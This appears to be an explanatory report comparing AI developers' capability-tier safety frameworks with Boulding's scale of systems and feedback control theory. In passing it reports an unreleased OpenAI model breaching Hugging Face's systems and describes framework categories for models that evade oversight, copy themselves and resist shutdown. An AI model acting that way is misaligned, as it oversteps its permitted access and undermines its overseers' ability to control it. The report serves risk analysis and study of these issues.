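# Classifying AI systems by feedback and self-maintenance rather than by capability level

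## Capability tiers and what a risk classification should do

A risk classification for artificial intelligence (AI) sorts AI systems into grades so that the people who build, buy or regulate them know what precautions each one needs. The grades depend heavily on the properties used to assign them. For example, one AI might have a professor's knowledge of virology but only answer questions, doing nothing between them. A twenty-line script with almost no knowledge might check the load on a company's servers every minute and rent another machine whenever the load is high. If every new machine adds a little load of its own, each rental leads to another, and the company has a very large bill by morning.

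The virology AI would rank far above the script on a test of knowledge or skill. That ranking is reasonable, because a malicious user could learn something terrible from the virology AI. But nobody could use it to predict the bill, which comes from the script repeatedly acting on its own results.

The companies that build the most advanced AI grade it mostly by capability, meaning what a model can do. In 1956 the economist Kenneth Boulding published a scale that grades things of any kind by how they are organised. Its first four levels are static structures, mechanisms, feedback control, and open systems that maintain themselves. It is an open question whether this scale would sort AI risks more usefully than capability does. Parts of the idea appear in several literatures, but apparently nobody has published a standard version of the whole, so any application of the scale to AI without a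 named source is this report's own.

### Models, systems and boundaries

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts these weights, over many examples or many attempts at a task, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. A language model, the kind that familiar chatbots run on, takes in text and produces more text. Deployment means putting a model to use, externally for customers or internally for the developer's staff.

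A model is a file of numbers that does nothing on its own. An AI system is the model together with the computers, interface, data and permissions that let it do something. Some systems include a scaffold, software that gives a language model tools, memory and repeated turns. The model can then choose an action, receive the result and choose the next action. A system that works this way is an agent.

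The assessed risk therefore depends on the system boundary, the line between the system under study and its surroundings. If an analyst draws it around the weights alone, the system is a file. If the boundary also includes the scaffold, the system can act. A still wider boundary would include the people who use the agent and respond to it. No single one of these boundaries is the correct one, and two careful people can disagree about the risk of "the same AI" because they drew different boundaries.

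### How a capability tier works

A capability tier is a risk grade that a developer gives a model based on what the model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies built partly on such grades. Three of these policies matter most here. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was at version 3.3, in force since 26 May (Anthropic 2026). Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, the fourth version since May 2024 on the company's page for *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but the company has since begun to rewrite it and seems not to have published a successor.

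The companies call their grades by names such as "AI Safety Level" and "Critical Capability Level". Here, "capability tier" refers to all of these grades. Outside those names, "level" means a step on Boulding's scale.

Defining a capability tier starts with a threat scenario, an account of how the harm would come about. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) looks for the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria: the harm has a plausible causal path, tests can measure the capability behind it, it is severe, it could not have been caused with the tools of about 2021, and it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion excludes slow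 harms that can be remedied. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in the 2025 revision, arguing in part that many of the problems it raises need society-wide remedies.

Google DeepMind defines the threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to take the path to harm. OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger, High for a model that significantly increases an existing risk and Critical for one that creates a new kind of risk. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with only basic technical training real help towards making a known weapon. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole production cycle without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI dropped its earlier "low" and "medium" grades because they played no part in how it ran the framework.

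Nobody can measure "real help towards a known weapon" directly, so the developer needs tests that stand in for it. OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores fixed beforehand, and follows up where necessary with slower work such as laboratory studies and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, inside the best available scaffold, to approximate what a determined attacker would get. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better scaffold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to give warning before a model could reach the tier between full assessments.

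The tier then determines the safeguards. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. Until OpenAI has specified what would be adequate for Critical, it is supposed to halt further development. Google DeepMind recommends a level of protection against weight theft for each tier, using a scale from RAND, a policy research institute. It recommends Security Level 2 with additions for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, and Security Level 4 for one that could, at similar cost, replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities.

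OpenAI's model Astra went through these steps in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattacks carried out without a person directing them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, described the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, held back its largest planned run, and begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical grade because, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical.

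That same summer, another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Safeguards that start at deployment come too late for a model that does damage from inside a research environment. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go further than the Preparedness Framework. By late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run could continue.

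### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic has been the most open about problems with the procedure. Its first policy, from September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments to apply stricter safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a given threshold. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

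Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite. One reason, given in the accompanying post (Anthropic, 2026), is that the thresholds turned out far more ambiguous than the company had expected. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were out by the time such studies finished. The other reasons were that governments had moved slowly, in a political climate hostile to regulation, and that some of the old policy's safeguards for later tiers might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its highest security standard as not currently possible.

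Anthropic therefore split the policy in two. One part lists the safeguards it plans to apply whatever its competitors do. The other maps capabilities to safeguards more fully and is now a recommendation to the whole industry. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. It grades itself on the goals but does not treat them as binding. Each Risk Report covers the model's capabilities, the ways the model might cause harm and the defences in place, and ends with an overall judgement of risk. Outside reviewers must examine the report in some circumstances.

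The rewrite was still ambiguous. Readers soon pointed out that one threshold, about AI compressing two years of progress into one, could mean doubling either the speed at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity need not double the speed of improvement. In April, Anthropic issued version 3.1 to clarify that it meant the speed of improvement.

### METR's time horizon

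Much of the difficulty is in measuring capability. One of the most closely watched measures is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that the AI would have a 50% chance of completing.

The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets it out, begins with people. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then puts a model in a scaffold and gives the resulting agent six attempts at each task. Finally it fits a curve to the successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h the AI's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

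P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β governs how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon lies where (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so if β happened to be 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon at 50% would have a two-hour horizon at 80%.

The figure has been rising fast. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which joined the chart in August 2025. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its set of tasks could no longer support them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

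METR states that a 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon does not measure how long an agent keeps running or whether it keeps any memory between jobs.

Under close scrutiny from statisticians and outside analysts, the trend in METR's time horizons has held up better than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. METR (2026) had already found in March that correcting a single modelling mistake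 lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster can use a reliable trend with uncertain values, but the uncertainty is more awkward for a developer with a capability tier, who has to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

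The tasks may also not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that, at 80% success, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark-based figures are estimates from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. The direction of the gap is believable, though, because METR's own researchers have found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse again when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

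### What the frameworks cover besides test scores

The companies use judgment as well as test scores to assign tiers. At OpenAI, a committee of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores together with everything else known about the model. Google DeepMind says its assessments often involve subjective analysis. One of its thresholds depends largely on what happens when people use the model. A model reaches the tier for accelerating research if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind expects this acceleration to come more from models built into workflows than from any model alone, so it recommends somewhat less stringent protection of the weights.

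A model's surroundings also matter. OpenAI reopens an assessment when deployment conditions change significantly, such as when it releases the weights or lets customers train the model further. It will also accept an argument that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is safe purely because the system gives it no channel for doing the harm or no means of persisting long enough to finish it. The monitoring rules of August 2026 cover training and evaluation runs only when the model both has tools and is above a certain capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by whether the model is running in research, among staff, or in the hands of the public.

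Some of the grades concern autonomous behaviour directly. Google DeepMind has a tier for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when it understands its own deployment and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. This tier is "Tracked", which is below "Critical" and brings proportionately lighter safeguards. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" as research categories, meaning dangers it studies but hasn't yet given their own thresholds. The second is roughly the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources to keep going. Both capabilities belonged to a tracked category, Model Autonomy, before 2025, and OpenAI moved them because it thought the threat scenarios were not mature enough. The frameworks therefore already include the behaviour that Boulding's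 scale would put nearest the top, but in their lower or less settled parts.

### Five tests for a risk classification

Comparing two ways of grading AI systems requires a standard that neither was designed to meet. The five tests below are this reference's own, and no company or standards body has adopted them as a set. The list may well be incomplete.

1. The grade predicts the kind of harm. Anyone who knows the grade should have some idea what to worry about, whether an epidemic or a runaway bill. The company frameworks manage this by keeping a separate scale for each danger. A general measure such as the time horizon does much worse, since the same 16 hours could describe a diligent programmer or an intruder.

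2. The grade predicts severity. Higher grades should go with worse outcomes, at least on average. A scale that put the heating control of a house in the same grade as the control of a national power grid would be little use to a regulator, however neatly it described them both. Definitions can't settle this one. OpenAI writes severity into its thresholds, but a threshold marks what could happen in a scenario, and only incidents and near misses can show whether the scenario was the right one.

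3. Different people assign the same grade. Two competent assessors with the same evidence should agree. On AI that speeds up AI research, even the definitions differ between companies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress. One form of OpenAI's Critical threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's acceleration tier requires only that progress be "substantially" faster than before. A single model could pass one of these and fail another. Agreement is hard even inside one company: Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, and added that ruling this out was becoming more subjective than it liked.

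4. Small changes to a system do not make the grade meaningless. AI systems change constantly after their developers have graded them. Somebody adds a tool, or a memory, or a better prompt. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its own evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, which can raise a score with no change to the weights at all. A grade that jumps about with every such adjustment is useless, and so is one that stays put when a chatbot acquires a scaffold and starts to act. The test is whether the grade moves when the danger does.

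5. The grade indicates a safeguard. Someone has to do something differently because of it. OpenAI's discarded "low" and "medium" failed here, and Anthropic's ASL-4 was never much more than a name for safeguards that the company had yet to work out.

The tests conflict to some extent. A coarse scale with two or three obvious grades is easy to agree on, and editing a prompt rarely changes a system's grade, but the scale groups together systems of very different severity. Finer grades could separate those systems, though they would also create more borderline cases and more disagreement about how to classify them.

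## Boulding's scale of systems and its two lowest levels

Boulding devised his scale because he thought scientists in different fields could no longer understand one another. In *General Systems Theory*, Boulding (1956) complained that physicists talked only to physicists and economists only to economists, so specialists might never learn that another field already had an idea they needed. He wanted a body of theory more general than the separate sciences but with more content than mathematics. He credited the name "general systems theory" and many of its ideas to the Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy.

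Boulding saw two ways to build such a theory. One was to collect phenomena that turn up in many sciences, such as growth or the rise and fall of populations. The other was to arrange theories by the complexity of the things they describe, which would produce a "system of systems". He had in mind the periodic table, where chemists spent decades looking for unknown elements to fill the gaps. A table of theories might similarly show where science lacked a theory.

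### The nine levels

The arrangement he suggested runs as follows, with his own examples for the first four levels.

1. Static structures, or "frameworks": the arrangement of atoms in a crystal, the anatomy of a cell, the map of the earth.
2. Simple dynamic systems, or "clockworks", whose motions are predetermined: the solar system, levers, pulleys, and for the most part steam engines and dynamos.
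3. Control mechanisms, or "thermostats", which use information to hold a set value: a thermostat with its furnace, or the processes that keep conditions inside a body steady.
4. Open systems, or "cells", which maintain their own structure while material passes through them. Boulding counted flames and rivers as very simple cases.
5. Plants, whose cells divide the work among themselves.
6. Animals, which have sense organs and form a picture of their surroundings.
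7. Human beings, who use symbols and know that they know.
8. Social organisations, which consist of roles linked by communication.
9. Transcendental systems, a place kept for the unknowable.

"Mechanism" on its own will mean the second level, although Boulding also used the word for the third.

Boulding ranked theoretical models by complexity of organisation. He said nothing about danger, and his ranking gives no reason to expect systems at higher levels to be more dangerous. A large asteroid heading for the earth is a level-two system, but it is far more dangerous than an oak tree, which is at level five. Finding out whether AI systems at higher levels are riskier would require studying the systems themselves.

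Boulding claimed that each level, "in a sense", incorporates all those below it. An animal, for example, has an anatomy, moving parts, temperature control and a metabolism as well as its picture of the world. He therefore warned against accepting as final any analysis made at a lower level than the thing studied. His main example was his own subject, economics, where theory was still mostly at level two although an economy is a social organisation, at level eight. He thought that knowing some economics would probably still help anybody trying to manipulate an economy, but he expected such simple models to fail now and then.

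Boulding's claim that each level incorporates the ones below it fits AI poorly. He found it "almost inconceivable" that people would make a machine that could write a poem, but chatbots now do so routinely. He thought language was the clearest mark of level seven, which implies that anything able to use it also has the properties of the lower levels, including self-maintenance. Chatbots use language but don't maintain themselves. The organisation theorist Louis Pondy had noticed the problem by the 1970s, when he suggested that some sophisticated software might belong at level six without showing the kind of growth that defines level five. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, was more careful than Boulding. He wrote that higher levels presuppose lower ones "as a rule", and described his own table of the levels as "impressionistic and intuitive".

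The scale has been influential but has not become a standard. In *Systems hierarchies and management*, Martinelli (2001) reviewed 18 such schemes, starting with Boulding's, and proposed a new one. In *There Is No Common Basis for Integrating Analyses of Hierarchy in Nature*, Jagers op Akkerhuis (2025) still found no agreed way to combine them. For AI systems, then, the first four levels are best read narrowly, as describing whether systems move, correct themselves and keep themselves going, not what they know.

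### Static structures

A static structure is an arrangement of parts considered without regard to change over time. The parts may actually move, as almost everything in nature does. Boulding put the solar system on two levels: it is a static structure as a layout of sun and planets, and a clockwork as a set of bodies in motion. He described the Copernican revolution as the discovery of a better static structure. Pondy adds that anything at level two has a level-one description at any given moment. Whether something counts as a static structure therefore depends partly on the analyst, much as the system boundary does.

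A stored weights file is one of the clearest examples of a static structure in AI, since its numbers stay the same until somebody edits or deletes them. A lookup table, such as a printed list of tide times, is also a static structure. The table together with a person or program that looks things up in it is a mechanism.

A model's weights are a static file that can't act on its own, yet AI companies guard them more closely than almost anything else they own. RAND's reason is that an attacker who obtained the weights could exploit the model for the attacker's own purposes. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The owner also can't recall the copy or monitor its users. The thief can train the model further to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and can add a scaffold that makes the static structure part of an agent on a computer the owner doesn't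 control.

The advantage gained by stealing a model's weights may not last long. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Capabilities can also be copied through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This requires access to the running model but not to its weights. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six companies based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

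Anyone who judged the file only by its level on Boulding's scale would leave it unguarded. The protection it needs depends on its capabilities once running and on who could run it.

### Mechanisms

A mechanism is a system that moves or computes in a fixed way and does not use its results to correct itself. One example is an image classifier run once, which takes a photograph and outputs a label. If the label is wrong, the classifier has no way to detect the error, and it would give the same photograph the same wrong label tomorrow. Running it on a million unrelated photographs would not change its level.

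Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, but this doesn't affect their classification either. Boulding put atoms and molecules at level two even though physics describes them by probabilities.

Two competent assessors could disagree about where to place a language model giving one answer, though this ought to be one of the easy cases. The model produces text a piece at a time, and each piece joins the input for the next. Many models also write out some reasoning first, and may correct errors on the way. An assessor who draws the boundary around a single step will see outputs returning as inputs, and might reasonably put the model at level three. If the boundary is around the whole answer, all of this happens inside it, and no effect of the answer on the world returns to the model, so the model is a mechanism, though a very elaborate one. The wider boundary seems better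 for judging risk, since any harm begins when somebody receives the answer.

Some mechanisms run away. Boulding's example is a sum of money at compound interest. If the sum starts at S and earns a rate r each year, after t years it is

S(1 + r)^t,

which grows without limit. Each year's interest earns interest in the next, so there is feedback in the broad sense that output affects later input. But nothing compares the sum with a target, and Boulding left it at level two. The script that keeps renting servers has a target of a kind, a load that it tries to stay below, so it belongs at level three. The growth that makes it so expensive, however, is already possible one level down. A regulator who took "level two" to mean "can't escalate" would be making a mistake.

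### Whether a very large mechanism is still a mechanism

Size does not determine a system's level on Boulding's scale. He placed even "quite complicated machines" mostly at level two, and Pondy makes the principle explicit, holding that neighbouring levels differ by wholly new properties. Pondy gives the example of an organisation chart of the US government, which is very complicated but still a static structure. A huge language model that gives one answer and stops belongs in the same class as the pulley, because it gets no more correction from the world than a pocket calculator does.

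There is a decent argument on the other side that a trained classifier differs in kind from a lookup table. If a picture has 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, there are 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236. A table that listed a label for each one could match any classifier perfectly, but nobody could build it, because the universe has only around 10^80 particles by von Bertalanffy's estimate. He used such "immense" numbers to argue that some things that are logically possible for a machine are impossible for any machine in practice. A real classifier fits in a file of ordinary size because it relies on regularities that training found in the pictures, rather than a separate entry for each. Finding such regularities is arguably most of what people mean by intelligence.

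However, the difference is in how the system gets from input to output, not in whether the output returns to the system as input. Boulding places this difference much higher on his scale, at level six, where he wrote that a knowledge structure comes between stimulus and response. This is largely why, in his view, animals are hard to predict. A large language model may well have something like that structure while lacking the self-maintenance of level four.

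The virology AI that only answers questions is therefore a mechanism, in the same class as a steam engine. This classification is correct, but it omits the reason to worry about the AI, which is what a reader could do with its answers. Boulding warned against analyzing systems at too low a level, and his warning applies here to his own scale.

### The classification of 1943

Thirteen years before Boulding's paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified systems by their behaviour, without looking inside them. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that an outsider could detect. The paper grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*,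 but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between an actual state and an intended one.

The classification is a tree with five branch points. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as when somebody throws a ball. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, as with a target-seeking torpedo. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful, although its maker had a purpose, because the clock isn't moving towards any final state.

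Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback, meaning signals from the goal that guide the action while it is under way. A snake striking at a frog probably gets no such signals, because the strike is over before any signal about the frog's movement could reach the snake's muscles. Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Predictions also differ in order. The cat forecasts one path, a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to forecast two, and an archer needs a still higher order of prediction.

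A single answer from a language model is most like the snake's strike. It is arguably directed at a goal, such as satisfying a request, but the model gets no feedback on whether it has met that goal while producing the answer. Boulding's scale has no separate level for goal-directed action without feedback, so the answer would presumably fall at level two, with clocks.

The tree also divides Boulding's third level, control mechanisms. This level includes a thermostat, a torpedo that steers towards a ship's current position, and a gun that keeps adjusting its aim to where an aircraft will be. The 1943 scheme classes the thermostat and the torpedo as non-predictive and the gun as predictive, probably of the second order, since it has to allow for the paths of both the aircraft and the shell. The difference might matter to people overseeing AI agents, if one agent only reacts to their corrections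 and another anticipates them.

On the other hand, the tree has nothing that corresponds to Boulding's fourth level. Whether a system maintains itself depends on its organisation, which the method excludes by design. De Florio (2014), in *Behavior, Organization, Substance*, contrasts the two schemes in these terms and concludes that Boulding's incorporates and extends the earlier one. That seems too generous to Boulding, because his third level drops the distinction between reacting and predicting.

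Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that each division in their scheme "singles out arbitrarily one feature" and leaves everything else as a shapeless remainder. The criteria also differ in kind, since the first concerns energy, the second an observer's interpretation and the third signals. They could equally have divided behaviour into continuous and discontinuous, but they kept their version because it drew attention to purpose and prediction and worked for both machines and animals. The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised it in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that there seemed to be little in their paper to which he did not emphatically object.

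A similar criticism applies to Boulding, who offered his levels only as "a possible arrangement". The second level adds motion to the first, the third adds information, and the fourth adds a flow of material. Wilby (2006), in *An essay on Kenneth E. Boulding's General Systems Theory*, sees four different frameworks underneath the nine levels. Someone who places an AI system on the scale is therefore answering several separate questions, and readers can't tell from the level number alone which question determined the placement.

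### Von Bertalanffy on machines and organisms

Von Bertalanffy cared most about the step from the third level to the fourth. He thought American biologists, impressed by computers and self-steering missiles, had begun to treat feedback as the whole of systems theory. He considered feedback machines an important but special class of self-regulating system.

Von Bertalanffy describes a feedback machine as regulating itself through arrangements that are already in place. Information about the result returns to the input and the machine adjusts, but its parts stay as they were. In an open system, the parts themselves are always breaking down, and the system replaces them with material from outside. A structure lasts at one scale because its components are steadily exchanged at the scale below, so an organism lasts by replacing its cells and a cell by replacing its molecules. Von Bertalanffy called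 this kind of regulation primary and feedback secondary, because feedback relies on structures that the metabolism has to maintain.

Von Bertalanffy also described feedback systems as open to information but closed to matter and energy. Taken literally this looks wrong, since a furnace under a thermostat burns fuel all winter, but it holds up if he meant that the fuel only heats the house and none of it rebuilds the furnace. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* (Drack and Pouvreau, 2015) reports that W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication), defined the field in nearly the opposite way, as the study of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". The two men were probably making different points, as Ashby seems to have meant that no outside influence goes unaccounted for.

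The two kinds of system also become more organised in different ways. A feedback machine does so "reactively", by learning from information fed into it, while an open system can do so "actively", because of conditions within it. By this criterion a trained AI model belongs with feedback machines, however much it has learned. The computers that run it use a lot of electricity, but they don't use it to replace their own worn-out chips, so at present people do that. Drack and Pouvreau regard the two approaches as complementary. A living body needs both, because feedback keeps its blood sugar steady and metabolism renews the organs that regulate it.

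## Feedback control and the thermostat

The thermostat is Boulding's example of the third level, and it has few enough parts to make feedback control easy to define exactly. A sensor measures the temperature of the room. The thermostat compares this reading with a target someone has set, say 20 degrees, and switches the furnace on or off depending on the difference, called the error. The furnace changes the temperature, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. Feedback control is this repeated use of new measurements to reduce the gap between a measured state and a target.

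FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control engineering textbook, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation (acting on the world). The loop is closed if these parts form a cycle and open if something breaks the cycle. A heater on a timer is open-loop, since it runs from six to eight every morning even if the room is already hot.

People built feedback control devices long before they had a theory of them. Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose* traces the first documented one to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. His water clock needed a steady flow, but water runs out of a full vessel faster than out of a nearly empty one. He kept the level constant with a mechanism much like the float in a modern toilet tank.

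### Negative and positive feedback

When the water in a toilet tank falls, the float falls with it and opens a valve. Water flows in and lifts the float, which closes the valve again. This is negative feedback, because the effect of a change opposes the change. In positive feedback, the effect adds to the change, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and feeds it back to the amplifier until the speaker howls. "Negative" and "positive" refer only to the direction of the effect, not to whether it is desirable. Compound interest, for example, is positive feedback that savers usually welcome.

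Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that engineers in the 1940s used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns as input. In the narrow sense, the only one that counts as feedback control, the machine's distance from a goal controls what it does next. Positive feedback can't hold anything at a target by itself, but a negative feedback loop can limit a positive one, as control rods limit the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

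A designer can also intend negative feedback and get positive feedback. The server-renting script's designer expected each new machine to reduce the load, but if a machine adds more load than it relieves, the loop drives the load away from its target.

These labels work well only for simple loops. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, says that feedback exists between two parts whenever each affects the other. Practical engineers objected that this would put feedback inside an ordinary pendulum, between its position and its momentum. Ashby didn't think the exact definition mattered much, because the concept becomes less useful as the number of parts grows. Four parts that all affect one another contain twenty circuits, and knowing the properties of all twenty still wouldn't give complete information about the whole. An AI system with a model, a memory and several tools can easily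 have that many connections, so a single label for its feedback would probably mislead.

### What has to return

Whether a chatbot counts as a closed-loop system depends on how strictly feedback is defined. Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (2024), which proposes legal limits on such systems, calls a system closed-loop if its outputs go back in as inputs. A chatbot seems to qualify, since it reads its earlier replies before writing the next one. Jordan Reynolds, commenting on the proposal, wanted a narrower definition that also requires an evaluation of the output to go back in. A model that only reads its own text is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the next item from the earlier ones, and it may have no objective to check the text against.

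The narrower definition fits the thermostat better, with one adjustment. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, but that measurement becomes an evaluation only when the thermostat compares it with the target. Feedback control should therefore require that a system gets information about the results of its actions and that comparing this information with a target changes what the system does next. Suppose a user asks a language model for exactly 100 words. If the model writes until it stops, its output returns as input at every step, but nothing controls the length. If a program counts the words and makes the model rewrite the text until the count is 100, the model and the program together are a feedback controller.

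By this test, a single answer from a language model stays at level two. A model that checks its own draft against the request is a borderline case. It makes a real comparison, but it has no independent measurement and may make the same mistake in the check as in the draft.

*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems so far as static learned mappings, which turn inputs into outputs in a fixed way. It says the closest AI counterpart to feedback control is online reinforcement learning, in which a system keeps learning from the results of its actions while it acts. A fixed model can still be part of a feedback loop. The word-counting program, for example, creates one without changing the model's weights.

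### Acting before there is an error

A thermostat responds to a cold night only after the room has cooled. Feedforward control responds to the disturbance itself. For example, a heating system with an outdoor sensor could turn up the furnace when the outside temperature drops, before the room cools. Ashby contrasts a mouse that reacts to the threat of a cat and reaches its hole before the cat can strike with a laboratory water-bath whose thermostat gets no information about a cold flask until the flask has begun to cool the water.

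Feedforward works only as well as the designer's knowledge of what the disturbance will do. The outdoor sensor doesn't help if somebody leaves a bedroom window open. Antsaklis (2011), in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, gives this kind of uncertainty as the reason for using feedback. The lecture slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control* make a similar point about the process industries, that feedback corrects a deviation whatever caused it and the engineer needs to know very little about the process.

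But feedback can't be perfect. If a thermostat held the room at exactly 20 degrees, the reading would never change and the thermostat would have no information to act on. Ashby concluded that a controller of this kind has to let small errors happen in order to prevent large ones. That is acceptable in a house, where nobody minds half a degree, but dangerous in a laboratory full of lethal viruses, where the first error may itself be disastrous.

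Capability testing before release is a kind of feedforward control, because the developer acts on a threat before an incident occurs. Like other feedforward control, it is weak where foresight fails, since the developer must correctly predict how a capability would lead to harm. Monitoring after release can catch problems nobody foresaw, but only after they have begun.

### One controller, two loops

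Even a loop with the right target and the right direction of correction can go badly wrong if the information arrives late. Let e(t) be the error at step t, in degrees above the target, and let k be the strength of the correction, the fraction of the measured error that the controller tries to remove at each step. If the measurement is immediate, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t).

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − k. The error shrinks toward zero if this factor is between −1 and 1, so the loop settles when 0 < k < 2. If k is between 0 and 1, the temperature approaches the target from one side, and if k is between 1 and 2, it overshoots at every step, but by less each time.

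Now put the sensor in a thick case, so that each reading reaches the controller one step late. The controller applies the same rule to an older error:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1).

To see when this loop settles, try a solution in which each step multiplies the error by a constant λ, so that e(t) = λ^t. Substituting it and dividing by λ^(t−1) gives

λ² − λ + k = 0.

The error dies away if both solutions for λ are smaller than 1 in absolute value. For k between 0 and 1/4, both are real numbers between 0 and 1. For k above 1/4, both are complex numbers with absolute value √k, and the error oscillates. The delayed loop therefore settles only for 0 < k < 1, half the range of the immediate loop.

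At k = 1.2, only one of the two loops settles. Suppose the room is on target until a burst of sunshine makes it one degree too warm at step 0. The errors, in degrees, are then as follows.

| Step | No delay | One step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.008 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | −1.16 |
| 5 | −0.0003 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 1.91 |
| 7 | 0.0000 | 1.29 |
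| 8 | 0.0000 | −1.01 |
| 9 | 0.0000 | −2.55 |

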